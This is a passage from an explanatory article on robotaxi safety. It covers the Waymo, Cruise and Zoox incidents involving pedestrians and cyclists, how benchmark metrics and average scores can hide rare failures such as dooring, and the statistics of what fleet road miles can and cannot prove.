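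Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) quotes Koopman's comparison with young drivers, who react faster than old ones but have worse safety records. He also suggests that a careful driver might have avoided the school. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If she was briefly visible through or over the queue, the robotaxi might have had more warning than Waymo's account suggests.

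NHTSA is investigating whether the robotaxi was cautious enough, including whether it kept to the speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. The agency asked Waymo how its software detects school zones and groups of children. Waymo replied, but the public copy contains only the questions. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times on November 9, 2026, mentioned the investigation but reported no result.

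The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's inquiry into Waymo's behaviour around school buses to take 12 to 24 months. If the Santa Monica investigation takes as long, it will finish between early 2027 and early 2028.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also gives this distance.

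Before the first impact, the Cruise car had detected the woman and tracked her as a pedestrian on the crossing. Almost no forecast based on her walking could have put her in the Cruise car's lane a moment later, because the other car caused that movement. As with a cyclist and an opening door, the useful evidence was the relation between two road users. A robotaxi that forecast the collision between the other car and the woman could have started slowing before she fell.

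The second error came after the Cruise car had hit her. In a recall report that November, Cruise told NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying put. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's side cameras still showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not track them.

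A car cannot rely on the force of an impact to tell it where a person is. If a car weighing 1,700 kg hits a person of 70 kg at 8 m/s and they move on together, the car slows by

8 × 70 / (1,700 + 70) = 0.3 m/s

Hard braking at 7 m/s² has the same effect in less than 0.05 s. The software therefore has to combine the shock with the person's last known position and whatever the cameras still show.

Pulling over is often sensible after a light side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is a terrible choice if somebody may be under the car. The planner should compare the harm of each mistake, as it does when overtaking a cyclist who might swerve. Even a 1 percent probability that somebody is under the car justifies blocking a lane for several minutes.

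In Santa Monica, the robotaxi stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Waiting was much safer than driving off automatically. However, the girl had already got up and walked away, so the software did not have to handle a person it could no longer detect.

### The scooter rider beside the Zoox

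On May 8, 2025, a person on an electric scooter in San Francisco ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi that had stopped, and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that when one of its vehicles had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 m/s, it could lose track of a person lying at certain places right next to it and drive off. Zoox paused all its driverless operations and installed new software in the 270 affected vehicles by May 21. The company does not describe what the update changed.

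According to Zoox, the risk did not exist at higher speeds because a moving vehicle was very unlikely to lose track of the person, and a separate system would detect an impact and alert remote assistance staff. But the robotaxi moved off even after the scooter had hit it. The recall report does not explain whether the impact system failed to detect the collision or was not designed to keep a stopped vehicle in place.

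A person who falls beside a car can disappear from a sensor's view without moving away. Suppose a lidar sits 0.3 m above the middle of a roof that is 1.7 m high and 1.8 m wide. The edge of the roof blocks its view downwards. The lidar can detect the head of a standing adult right beside the car, but if that person is lying down and their body is 0.3 m high, it can detect them only from about 4.2 m away from the car's side. Robotaxis therefore also need sensors lower down or at the corners, and even these can leave gaps. Zoox has not said where the gaps in its sensor coverage were.

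What the tracker does next depends on how it treats missing detections. Suppose that it is 99 percent certain that a person is beside the car, and that a sensor with a clear view would miss them one time in ten. After three scans without a detection, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to

99 × 0.1³ = 0.1 to 1

and the probability drops to 9 percent. The tracker might then delete the person, and would usually be right to do so. But if the person is lying in a blind area, the sensor would detect nothing whether they were there or not. The three empty scans are then no evidence at all, and the probability should stay at 99 percent.

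The software can treat a fallen person like the hypothetical road users behind a truck, except that this person's last position is known. If an injured rider could get up and walk at 1.5 m/s, the reachable set would have a radius of 3 m after two seconds. The robotaxi should stay put until its sensors have checked all of that area or a remote employee has confirmed that the area is clear.

### A cyclist on the ground after hitting a door

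A cyclist who hits a car door and falls in front of a robotaxi can cause both kinds of error. The software was tracking an upright cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, and a moment later it has to track a person lying on the road and a bicycle sliding away from her. It may attach the cyclist's history to the bicycle and treat the person as a new, unknown object, much as Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions when it reclassified her.

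If the tracker instead keeps the right history but still predicts that the rider will move like an ordinary cyclist, the error is large, for example when the rider slides to a halt, decelerating at 5 m/s².

| Time after she hits the ground | Predicted distance ahead | Real distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 1.9 m |
| 1 s | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 2.5 m |

A robotaxi that planned to slow to the cyclist's speed would try to stay behind her predicted position, 10 m away, when she was actually lying 2.5 m away. The tracker has to keep her position and her classification as a person but quickly drop its assumptions about how she moves. A sudden drop in height, or a person and a bicycle separating, is a good reason to do this even before the classifier produces a stable new label.

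If the robotaxi stops in time, she may still be too close for its sensors to detect, as the scooter rider was. Her last known position is then a better guide to where she is than the next few scans that miss her, because she is probably still there.

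## Why good average prediction scores can hide rare failures

Software can predict the path of a swerving or fallen cyclist badly and still do well in published comparisons. Researchers compare trajectory predictors on public benchmarks, which are collections of recorded traffic with an agreed scoring method. The software receives the first few seconds of a recording and forecasts the next few. Its score usually depends on how far the forecast was from what happened. Older benchmarks mostly test predictions of other road users' paths, while several newer ones test predictions of the car's own path.

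### Errors in metres

Let p(t) be the predicted position at time step t, r(t) the real position and T the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ |p(t) − r(t)|

The final displacement error (FDE) counts only the last step:

FDE = |p(T) − r(T)|

If a model outputs k possible paths, benchmarks often score only the best one:

minADE(k) = smallest ADE among the k paths

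minFDE(k) = smallest FDE among the k paths

The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends too far from the real one. The limit is often 2 m:

miss rate = cases with minFDE(k) above the limit / all cases

The table shows these measures for two forecasts that a cyclist will ride straight on at 5 m/s. In the first case, a door opens and she swerves as in the earlier scenario, then rides straight again 1.6 m further left. In the second case, she has just hit the ground and slides to a halt.

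| Time after the forecast | Error if she swerves | Error if she falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.2 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 1.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 3 s | 1.6 m | 12.5 m |
| **ADE** | 1.1 m | 7.5 m |
| **FDE** | 1.6 m | 12.5 m |

With a limit of 2 m, the first forecast does not count as a miss, even though the cyclist is now in the path of the car behind her. These measures also ignore the direction of an error. If a car is 1.6 m further along its lane than predicted, the error is the same size but usually harmless.

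### Ten door cases among 10,000

Suppose that a benchmark contains 9,990 ordinary cases with an average error of 0.5 m, and 10 door cases with an average error of 4 m, roughly midway between the swerve and the fall. The overall average is

(9,990 × 0.5 + 10 × 4) / 10,000 = 0.5035 m

The door cases raise the average by only 3.5 mm. The next table compares two ways of improving the model.

| Change to the model | Average error |
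|---|---|
| None | 0.5035 m |
| Perfect forecasts in all door cases | 0.4995 m |
| 1 percent smaller errors in ordinary cases | 0.4985 m |

Slightly better predictions in ordinary traffic would therefore improve the score more than solving the door problem completely. The miss rate has the same weakness. If the model missed all 10 door cases and nothing else, its miss rate would be 0.1 percent.

A separate score for door cases would reveal the 4 m error. But ten cases are too few to prove that a model is good. Even if it forecast all ten correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent.

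### The best of six paths

Benchmarks accept several predicted paths for a good reason. If a cyclist might either pass a van on the left or stop behind it, a model limited to one path may score best on average by predicting a path between the two, which could run into the van's rear corner. A model that can give six paths can include both possibilities.

The minADE and minFDE metrics ignore the probabilities that a model assigns to its predicted paths. Suppose that three models all predict the same accurate path for a swerving cyclist, along with five paths in which she rides straight on. All three get the same scores for this case, even if they assign different probabilities to the swerve.

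| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the swerve | 30% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Error of the best path | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Penalty of (1 − p)² | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Penalty of −ln p | 1.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

All three models have the same minADE, but a planner that ignores paths with a probability below 1 percent would miss the swerve in model C. Some benchmarks add the penalty in the third row, where p is the probability of the best path. This penalty separates model A from the others but hardly distinguishes B from C, even though their probabilities for that path differ by a factor of 100. The logarithmic penalty in the last row does distinguish B from C.

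The best of a model's predicted paths can be much more accurate than the one it rates most likely, but a car has to choose a path before anyone can tell which is best. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning and then plans the car's path. For a small version of the model, the best of six paths was off by an average of 0.79 to 0.96 m over six seconds, depending on whether the model was given the route. In a separate test on the same collection of recordings, the path rated most likely was off by 2.12 m.

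### Scores for the hardest cases

Researchers can also rank test cases by difficulty and report the error on the hardest few percent. One way to find the hardest cases is to run a simple forecast, such as one that assumes constant speed and heading, and pick the cases with the largest errors. This score reveals failures that the overall average hides, but it can still leave out cases involving opening car doors.

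Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 4 m/s². It stops after 12.5 m, but a constant-velocity forecast puts it 30 m ahead after three seconds, an error of 17.5 m. The final error for the swerving cyclist was only 1.6 m. Ranking cases by error in metres would fill the hardest 1 percent with braking and turning vehicles, although the cyclist may be in much more danger.

*SAIL* (2026), which proposes a training method for rare movements, includes hard braking among its examples. An existing model and two versions of SAIL with parts removed predicted that braking vehicles would stop further along the road than they did. The same error would be dangerous if a self-driving car made it about a cyclist braking for an opening door.

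*RoCA* (2025) instead groups rare cases by manoeuvre. On the nuScenes dataset, an existing planner called PARA-Drive had an average error of 1.03 m when overtaking and 1.55 m in three-point turns. The paper omits collision rates for these manoeuvres because there were too few cases for a stable result. Grouping cases by manoeuvre makes specific weaknesses easier to find, but each group may be too small to measure collision rates reliably.

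### Why training neglects rare cases

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors, usually averaged over all examples. If the loss is proportional to the distance error, the 10 door cases above contribute 40 m of the 5,035 m total, or 0.8 percent. Better forecasts for these cases would therefore barely reduce the loss. According to *AMD* (2025), datasets contain plenty of common behaviour and little rare behaviour, and models do poorly on the rare kind.

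An old remedy is to give rare cases more weight. If each door case counts 100 times, the door cases make up 44 percent of the loss. But the network still has only ten door cases to learn from, and it may memorise those ten streets instead of learning how an opening door affects a cyclist.

Weighting also distorts probabilities. If the true probability of a swerve is 1 percent and each swerve counts 100 times in training, the network will learn a probability of about 50 percent. A planner that relied on this figure would slow down far too often. Engineers who know about the weighting can correct the figure by dividing the predicted odds by 100.

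*AMD* and *SAIL* use contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar cases alike and different cases differently. This can keep a few sharp turns distinct from thousands of straight paths. Older methods sort cases into clusters for a similar purpose. But if the input contains only paths, the network will represent a swerve around a door much like a swerve around a pothole, and will still be unable to predict either one before it begins.

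That information is often missing from the labels. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional that covers rare situations. According to the paper, brake lights, turn signals and gestures may be visible in the images, but the dataset does not label them separately. A model can still learn to use these cues, but no label shows which few pixels matter.

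The labels may also leave out the cyclists who are hardest to detect. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, describes a collection of 14,674 images from Beijing made for detecting cyclists. Its training labels cover only riders who are larger than 60 pixels, free of motion blur and less than 10 percent hidden, which would exclude a cyclist half hidden behind a parked car.

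Companies collect much of this data with their own cars, whose drivers or software presumably try to give cyclists plenty of room. The recordings then also contain few examples of what a cyclist does when a car passes too close, so a model trained on them has little evidence of how dangerous that is.

### Do any datasets label doors?

None of the large driving datasets described here has a separate label for dooring, though two of them probably include open doors.

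Waymo's researchers searched their driving data for the scenes in *WOD-E2E* using a list of criteria, including an interaction with an "open-door vehicle" on a narrow single-lane road and a cyclist losing control nearby. This suggests that Waymo can find open doors automatically in its own recordings. But the published dataset groups the open-door scenes with overtaking under single-lane manoeuvres. It has no labels for individual objects, so outside researchers would have to look through the videos for doors.

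Huang and colleagues mention opening doors as one example of a stationary vehicle obstructing the road, alongside broken-down cars and double parking. They selected the clips in three steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated more than 100,000 clips for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10, using only the front camera.
2. Human experts checked every clip with a rating of at least 5 and confirmed 82 percent of them as rare and relevant.
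3. The experts marked the moment at which the car had to make a decision.

An unusual event received a high rating only if it changed the car's behaviour. This sensibly excludes roadside curiosities, but it also lowers the rating of a clip in which the car should have slowed for an opening door and did not. The front camera also does not record a cyclist approaching from behind while a passenger gets out.

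The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, but only 0.4 percent of them are rated 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and extremely unusual hazards. The test set has 1,000 clips with the same mix of ratings, so about four of them are in this range.

A smaller, older collection, *Recognizing Car Fluents from Video* (2016), does record the state of car parts. It has 647 video clips with labels for changes such as a door, bonnet or boot opening. It could help train a classifier for open doors, but it was not made for predicting what cyclists do next.

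### Waymo's score from human raters

*WOD-E2E* contains 4,021 clips. Waymo scores models' plans for them using ratings from people instead of average displacement error (ADE), because ADE compares a plan only with the single path the recorded car took. A model that brakes behind a cyclist therefore loses points if the recorded car passed her safely.

For each scene, trained raters choose three possible paths for the car over the next five seconds. Each path starts with 10 points. The raters deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or slow progress. They can deduct more if a path has several faults. At least one path per scene must be acceptable.

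The software's plan receives the full rating, s, of a path if it stays close enough to it. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the plan may be up to 1.8 m to the side and 7.2 m ahead or behind after five seconds. The limits are tighter at lower speeds and after three seconds. Let m be the deviation divided by its limit, using whichever direction gives the larger result. If m is greater than 1, the score is

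s × 0.1^(m − 1)

A plan that goes 20 percent beyond the limit of a path worth 10 points scores 6.3, and one at twice the limit scores 1. The benchmark uses the path that gives the highest score, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

An average score can hide serious errors because the benchmark still gives 4 points out of 10 to a plan that runs over a cyclist. If a model scores 8 in 99 scenes and causes a fatal collision in the hundredth, its average is 7.96. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the benchmark averages the scores of eleven categories, which stops the common categories from dominating. But open doors share a category with ordinary overtaking, so good overtaking scores can still hide failures around open doors.

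The raters can also look at what other road users did later. If they know that a parked car's door stayed shut, they may judge that braking for the person inside was unnecessary. The rules do not require them to judge it this way, but a benchmark that penalised reasonable caution would encourage developers to make self-driving cars less cautious.

Even so, the ratings capture differences that ADE misses. Across 19 entries from different teams, Waymo found that the two scores were only mildly related. One model had one of the best ADEs but a lower rating than most. NVIDIA's results also show that a safer model can have a worse ADE. When its researchers added a reward for safety during training, the model's ADE rose slightly, from 1.92 to 1.94 m, while the share of cases in which it came too close to another road user fell from 6.2 to 3.7 percent.

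Huang and colleagues use a stricter rule for collisions. They combine five scores between 0 and 1, then convert the result to a scale of 100:

score = collisions × drivable area × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded driver)

Because the first two scores multiply the rest, a plan that scores 0 for collisions scores 0 overall, however comfortable it is. The collision score does not count crashes that are not the car's fault. Similarity to the recorded driver has the largest weight in the brackets, so the benchmark still depends on how well that person drove.

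### Why a recording is not a test drive

Most of these benchmarks are open-loop, which means the software's plan has no effect on what happens next. A cyclist in the recording rides the same way wherever the software would have driven the car.

Suppose the recorded car stayed well behind a cyclist, and she moved out early to pass a row of parked vehicles. If the software had driven up beside her instead, she might have stayed close to the parked vehicles' doors. The recording cannot show this because it contains only her reaction to the recorded car. A benchmark could therefore count an overtaking plan as safe or unsafe for the wrong reason.

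Small errors can also build up. If a car drifts 10 cm to the right every second, it is half a metre closer to the parked cars after five seconds. In an open-loop test, the next recording starts with the car back in the right place.

*WOD-E2E* reports that some studies got strong results on nuScenes without camera images, by continuing the car's earlier movement. This works because cars mostly keep moving as they were, but it would fail when a door opens. Waymo's researchers chose an open-loop test for their own dataset because realistic sensor simulation was too expensive.

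NVIDIA's researchers also tested their model in simulation, where it controlled the car while other road users followed their recorded paths. A simulated car behind may therefore hit the test car instead of braking, so NVIDIA also reports a result that excludes rear-end encounters.

### Driving models that reason about the scene

Newer driving models build on language models, which have learned a great deal about the world from text and images. Such a model may have learned that people get out of parked cars and that cyclists avoid doors, even if its driving data contains no example of both together.

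NVIDIA's model receives camera images and the car's recent movement, and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network then turns this into a path. NVIDIA trained and tested the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and added explanations to 700,000 clips. These explanations could include only causes that were visible before the decision.

| Test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
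|---|---|---|
| Best of six paths, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Best of six paths, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulation, left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulation, came too close to others | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

Reasoning reduced the error by about 5 percent in ordinary scenes and about 13 percent in difficult ones, where training data was probably scarce. The evidence that it reduced close encounters is much weaker. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 25 percent reduction, but the simulation had only 75 scenes, so the difference is less than one scene, well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA counted only the encounters that were the car's fault, the distance driven between incidents hardly changed.

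Writing out reasoning takes time, but it can be fast enough for driving. On NVIDIA's hardware, writing 40 words or parts of words took 70 ms of a total of 99 ms. Huang and colleagues' model took 1.7 s when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.2 s when it did not, and the slower version scored slightly lower. In the door scenario, the gap between the car and the cyclist would shrink by more than 9 m in that extra 1.5 s.

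The model benefited from explanations during training, even though it wrote none while driving. Its overall score rose from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, but its collision score rose only from 94.9 to 96.3. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road and driving more like the recorded human driver.

### Will more data solve the problem?

Progress is reasonable to expect, because larger fleets record more unusual events and language models can connect things that never appeared together in a driving dataset. Developers can also create missing cases artificially. For example, *Part-Level 3D Gaussian Vehicle Generation with Joint and Hinge Axis Estimation* (2026) is about generating realistic virtual cars with doors that open.

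But collecting more of everything may help only slowly. NVIDIA trained a small model on different amounts of data:

| Training clips | Best-of-six error |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.016 m |
| 500,000 | 0.880 m |
| 2,000,000 | 0.874 m |

The last fourfold increase in training data reduced the error by less than 1 percent. More data could still help, because NVIDIA kept the model small and the number of training steps fixed. In another test, a model 14 times as large reduced the error by 11 percent. The table covers general driving, so predictions for opening car doors could have improved greatly, or not at all, without visibly changing the results.

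Roadworks make up a large share of the dataset used by Huang and colleagues, so a good score for "rare situations" may largely reflect how well the model handles traffic cones and closed lanes. When they limited roadworks to 20 percent of the training clips, their model's score dropped from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also left less data overall, so they could not separate the effect of changing the mix of clips from the effect of having fewer of them.

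General knowledge of the world is not enough either. Without training on the new dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 73 percent of multiple-choice questions about movement, but only 38 percent of those about the risk of alternative actions. It located objects accurately in just 2.4 percent of cases. A much smaller model trained on the dataset scored 92, 83 and 52 percent on the same three tasks. Even so, when it had to write out another road user's path over five seconds, its average error was within a metre in only 0.2 percent of cases.

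NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.5 on the same dataset without having trained on it. This should not count too heavily against the model, because its collision score was similar to those of three models that had trained on the data, and it lost most of its points for driving differently from the recorded human driver.

A fairer test of both views would remove every scene with an opening door from the training data and then evaluate the model on those scenes alone. If the model slowed down for the cyclist, it would have applied general knowledge to a situation missing from its training data. If it failed, more driving data would help only to the extent that it included opening doors.

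### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A car could also drive more cautiously whenever it is in a situation unlike its training data, even if it can't predict what will happen. To do this, it needs a detector that separates familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues built an early detector of abnormal driving in *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021). They trained a network on 80 simulated scenes in which two cars drove normally on a two-lane highway. The network learned to compress the cars' movements into a short numerical description, and the detector raised an alarm if a new scene's description was far from those of the normal scenes. The researchers tested it on 33 other normal scenes and 33 with dangerous behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or pushing another car aside.

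With a threshold low enough to detect 95 percent of the abnormal moments, the detector also raised an alarm in 50 percent of the normal ones. A simple check for changes in velocity did worse, raising an alarm in 75 percent of them. As with the classifier for open doors, nearly all alarms would be false because abnormal moments are rare. If one moment in 10,000 on a real road were abnormal, only about one alarm in 5,300 would be correct.

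A car that slowed down half the time would hardly be useful, but slowing gently for a false alarm every few minutes would be reasonable, especially near cyclists.

A detector that uses only movement would also be late in the door scenario, because the cyclist's path looks normal until she swerves. Wiederer and colleagues analysed movement in segments of 1.5 s, but the cyclist reaches the door only a second after she begins to swerve. To detect the danger earlier, the detector would also need information about the parked car, but an occupied parked car is not unusual either.

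These detectors are more practical for choosing training data than for use on the road. Waymo's reviewers rejected about 70 percent of the driving that the automatic search had selected for *WOD-E2E*. That false alarm rate would be intolerable on the road, but a false alarm during data selection takes only a little of a reviewer's time, and the scenes that reviewers keep add rare situations to the next training set.

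## What road miles can and cannot prove about rare events

Robotaxi companies often answer doubts about rare situations by citing the distance their cars have driven. Those miles have an advantage over a benchmark because nobody selected the situations in advance. But they provide little evidence of how the cars handle an event they hardly ever encounter, even if the cars drive well the rest of the time.

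### The rule of three

Suppose that a car handles the same kind of situation n times without a collision. If the true probability of a collision is p each time, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

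p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 1 percent. The true rate might be zero or 0.9 percent, since the clean runs are consistent with both. With few trials, the rule overstates the bound. For ten clean runs it gives 30 percent, while the exact equation gives 26 percent, the figure used earlier for a benchmark with ten door cases.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, concluded that developers would need millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate safety by driving alone. They treated each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, so the distance needed without a single death is

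3 / (1.09 / 100 million) = 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance needed. This would show only that the cars were no more deadly than the average human driver. If somebody died during the test, the cars would have to drive even farther to show this.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
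| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 deaths would occur. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that.

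By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. The company says this is still too few to compare fatal crashes separately. Earlier figures show why. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. At the rate of human drivers in the same urban areas, the expected number was 1.1, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes either.

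### One door in 10 million miles

Suppose that a cyclist swerves around an opening door in front of a robotaxi once in every 10 million miles. This rate is an assumption, not a measurement. To show that the car fails in less than 1 percent of such encounters, a company needs 300 clean ones:

300 × 10 million = 3 billion miles

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that rate, driving 3 billion miles would take about 17 years.

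The next table shows how much the results depend on the assumed rate. The upper bounds come from the exact equation and apply only if every encounter went well.

| One encounter in | Encounters in 271 million miles | Upper bound on the failure rate | Miles needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 271 | 1.1% | 300 million |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% | 3 billion |
| 100 million miles | 3 | 63% | 30 billion |

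These calculations count all encounters equally, but a cyclist who swerves 30 m ahead tests the car very little, so the number of useful encounters would be smaller.

### Surprises that nobody has met yet

Engineers already know that dooring is a danger, but Koopman (2018) worked through an example about dangers they do not know of. He supposes that a fleet drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, or a thousand times in all. The benefit of fixing these surprises depends on how many kinds exist.

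| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met during the test | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, the engineers have fixed about a thousand faults and the car is 1 percent better.

Real roads probably contain both types. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common kinds and the other half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as in the table. Fixing every kind the fleet meets in the first billion miles doubles the average distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. Another billion miles of testing and fixing increases that distance by only about 20,000 miles, because nearly all the remaining risk is in kinds the fleet has not met. Koopman's blog post *Heavy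 Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could defeat any developer who only drives, waits for failures and fixes them.

He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and he was right to be cautious, because the argument depends on a distribution nobody has measured. It also depends on each fix covering only one kind of surprise, whereas a general rule, such as braking for any large obstacle, can cover thousands. In the same post, he accepts that generalising from recorded situations to wider classes will help.

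Waymo argues that at its scale many challenging situations, such as pedestrians appearing from behind parked cars, happen regularly, and that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle them. The low crash rates are good evidence about how the cars handle situations that happen regularly, but much weaker evidence about those that happen once in 100 million miles.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that an edge case can be an unfamiliar combination of ordinary things. A parked car, a cyclist and a lane of traffic are all ordinary. He expects more trouble as fleets grow, because more cars in more cities will meet more edge cases. He considers remote staff essential for dealing with these cases, but notes that they may need tens of seconds to understand a situation, so they cannot help when a door opens a second before a cyclist reaches it.

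No crash record could contradict his claim that edge cases cause the mistakes, because he defines every mistake that does not come from defective equipment as an edge case.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A developer can estimate from its own records how much of the tail is still unseen. The method goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good:

probability that the next surprise is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all surprises seen

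Suppose that a fleet has recorded 50 surprises.

| Kind of surprise | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Unusual roadworks | 21 |
| Vehicle blocking the lane | 14 |
| Opening car door | 7 |
| Loose animal | 3 |
| Five other kinds, once each | 5 |

The estimate is 5/50, so about one in ten future surprises will be of a kind not on the list. If the engineers fix all nine known kinds, roughly a tenth of the original risk of a surprise will remain. The method works because a kind seen only once could easily have been missed, and other kinds like it probably were.

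It also distinguishes Koopman's two cases. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear exactly once in a thousand surprises. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would, which gives an estimate of 99 percent and matches the risk that remains after the fixes.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the surprises. If a reviewer counted the seven doors as seven different kinds because the streets, the weather and the people opening them differed, the estimate would rise from 10 to 24 percent. Surprises belong to the same kind if the same fix would prevent them, but engineers may not know in advance which ones a fix will prevent. The estimate also does not measure harm, so the next new kind of surprise could cause a scratched bumper or a death.

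### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025) objected in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

If a company installs new software every four weeks and drives 3.3 million miles a week, each version covers about 13 million miles, or 1.3 door encounters at the assumed rate. Counting only the current version's encounters would leave almost no evidence. Counting all 27 encounters is reasonable if the updates affected only parking or route planning, but not if they changed how the car predicts cyclists. An update introduced Cruise's fault with articulated buses, for example.

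A reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agrees that conditions normally change, but defends the arithmetic, which assumes they don't, as a best case. If the miles could not support a safety claim even under unchanged conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It says that splitting them would weaken the statistics, that researchers also pool versions when they study automatic emergency braking, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release. Pooling is fine for measuring the average effect of the service so far, but it would hide a fault introduced in the latest version, because the older miles would dilute the fault's effect on the average.

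New cities raise a similar problem. Of the 271.3 million miles, 92.1 million were in Phoenix but only 8.6 million were in Atlanta, too few to expect even one door encounter. Cities with many cyclists and a lot of kerbside parking will also have more encounters per mile. None of the cities has much snow.

### What Waymo's miles show

The evidence is much stronger for common kinds of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower than the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. Injury crashes with cyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent, but a real increase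 could have gone undetected in the types with few crashes.

Waymo's safety page now covers almost five times that distance. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes up to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
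| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nine cyclist crashes is a small number, but chance alone cannot explain the difference from the 65 expected under the benchmark. If the benchmark is right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 74 to 94 percent.

Teoh and colleagues come to a similar conclusion about crashes in general, finding that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for people to report to the police was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. For cyclists, however, their preprint reports three Waymo crashes, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human one to almost four times as high.

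### Why the cyclist results differ

Part of the difference is chance, because the IIHS study ends in 2024 and covers only 50 million Waymo miles. But the two sources also disagree about human drivers. Dividing crashes by miles gives these rates:

| Crashes with cyclists per million miles | Waymo's page | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Waymo | 0.03 | 0.06 |

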